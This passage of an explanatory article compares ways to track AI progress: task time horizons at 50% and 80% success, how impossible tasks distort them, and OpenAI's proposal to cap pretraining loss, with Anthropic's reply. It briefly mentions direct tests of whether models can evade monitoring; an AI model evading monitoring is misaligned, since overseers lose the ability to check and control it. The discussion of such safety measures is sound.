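If the slope β stays the same, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and the two double at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found roughly this on METR's tasks. In OpenAI's data, β fell from about 1 to 0.66 because the success rate rose proportionally more on the longer tasks. Extending that flatter curve to short tasks suggests that agents barely improved on them. But if the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks were 33%, the 80% horizon would have nearly doubled in those seven months. The slow growth of the 80% horizon is therefore much less certain than the faster growth of the 50% horizon.

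Requests that no agent could complete shorten the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all requests, but only 59% to succeed at 50%. With β = 1, the impossible requests shorten the 80% horizon by 75% and the 50% horizon by 30%. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon.

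Naam's gap is also smaller at 50% success. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so the nine-hour extrapolation becomes about 35 to 53 hours, or 16 to 24 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's data.

The appropriate success rate depends on how people use AI. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if its results are easy to check, but one that works unsupervised may have to succeed far more than 80% of the time.

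### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring AI models by how well they predict text, which involves no tasks. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests that AI companies track this measure and agree on limits they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's internal code. That is a perplexity of about 2.5, which means its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between 2.5 equally likely tokens.

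Progress has yet another shape when measured by loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3. While the loss was nearly flat, the time horizon of OpenAI's models grew from under four minutes for GPT-4 to 3.6 hours for GPT-5.

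Loss measures only pretraining, so it misses progress made in later training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

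| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. If five points on this index also correspond to one doubling of the horizon, o3's horizon would be about 21 times as long as GPT-4o's. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

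Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that limiting pretraining alone could push them to do more reinforcement learning. He preferred to combine several checks, including capability indexes measured after training and direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss does not capture the gains from reasoning. His case for using it is that benchmarks saturate while loss stays informative, and that lower loss brings abilities nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects more new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. But he does not know what those abilities will be, so forecasting loss is not yet a way to forecast what AI will be able to do.

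Loss is also hard to compare between companies because they use different training data and test texts, and divide text into tokens differently. A model whose tokens are 10% longer on average will have about 10% higher loss per token, even if it predicts the text equally well. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in token length between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts it.

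Loss has a floor above zero because no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows where that floor is. Between GPT-4 and the model with a loss of 0.76, OpenAI removed 29% of the avoidable loss (the part above the floor) if the floor is 0.40, and 58% if it is 0.65. OpenAI expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor and each small reduction to bring a larger gain in intelligence. A loss curve that levels off could therefore accompany steady or even accelerating gains in ability.
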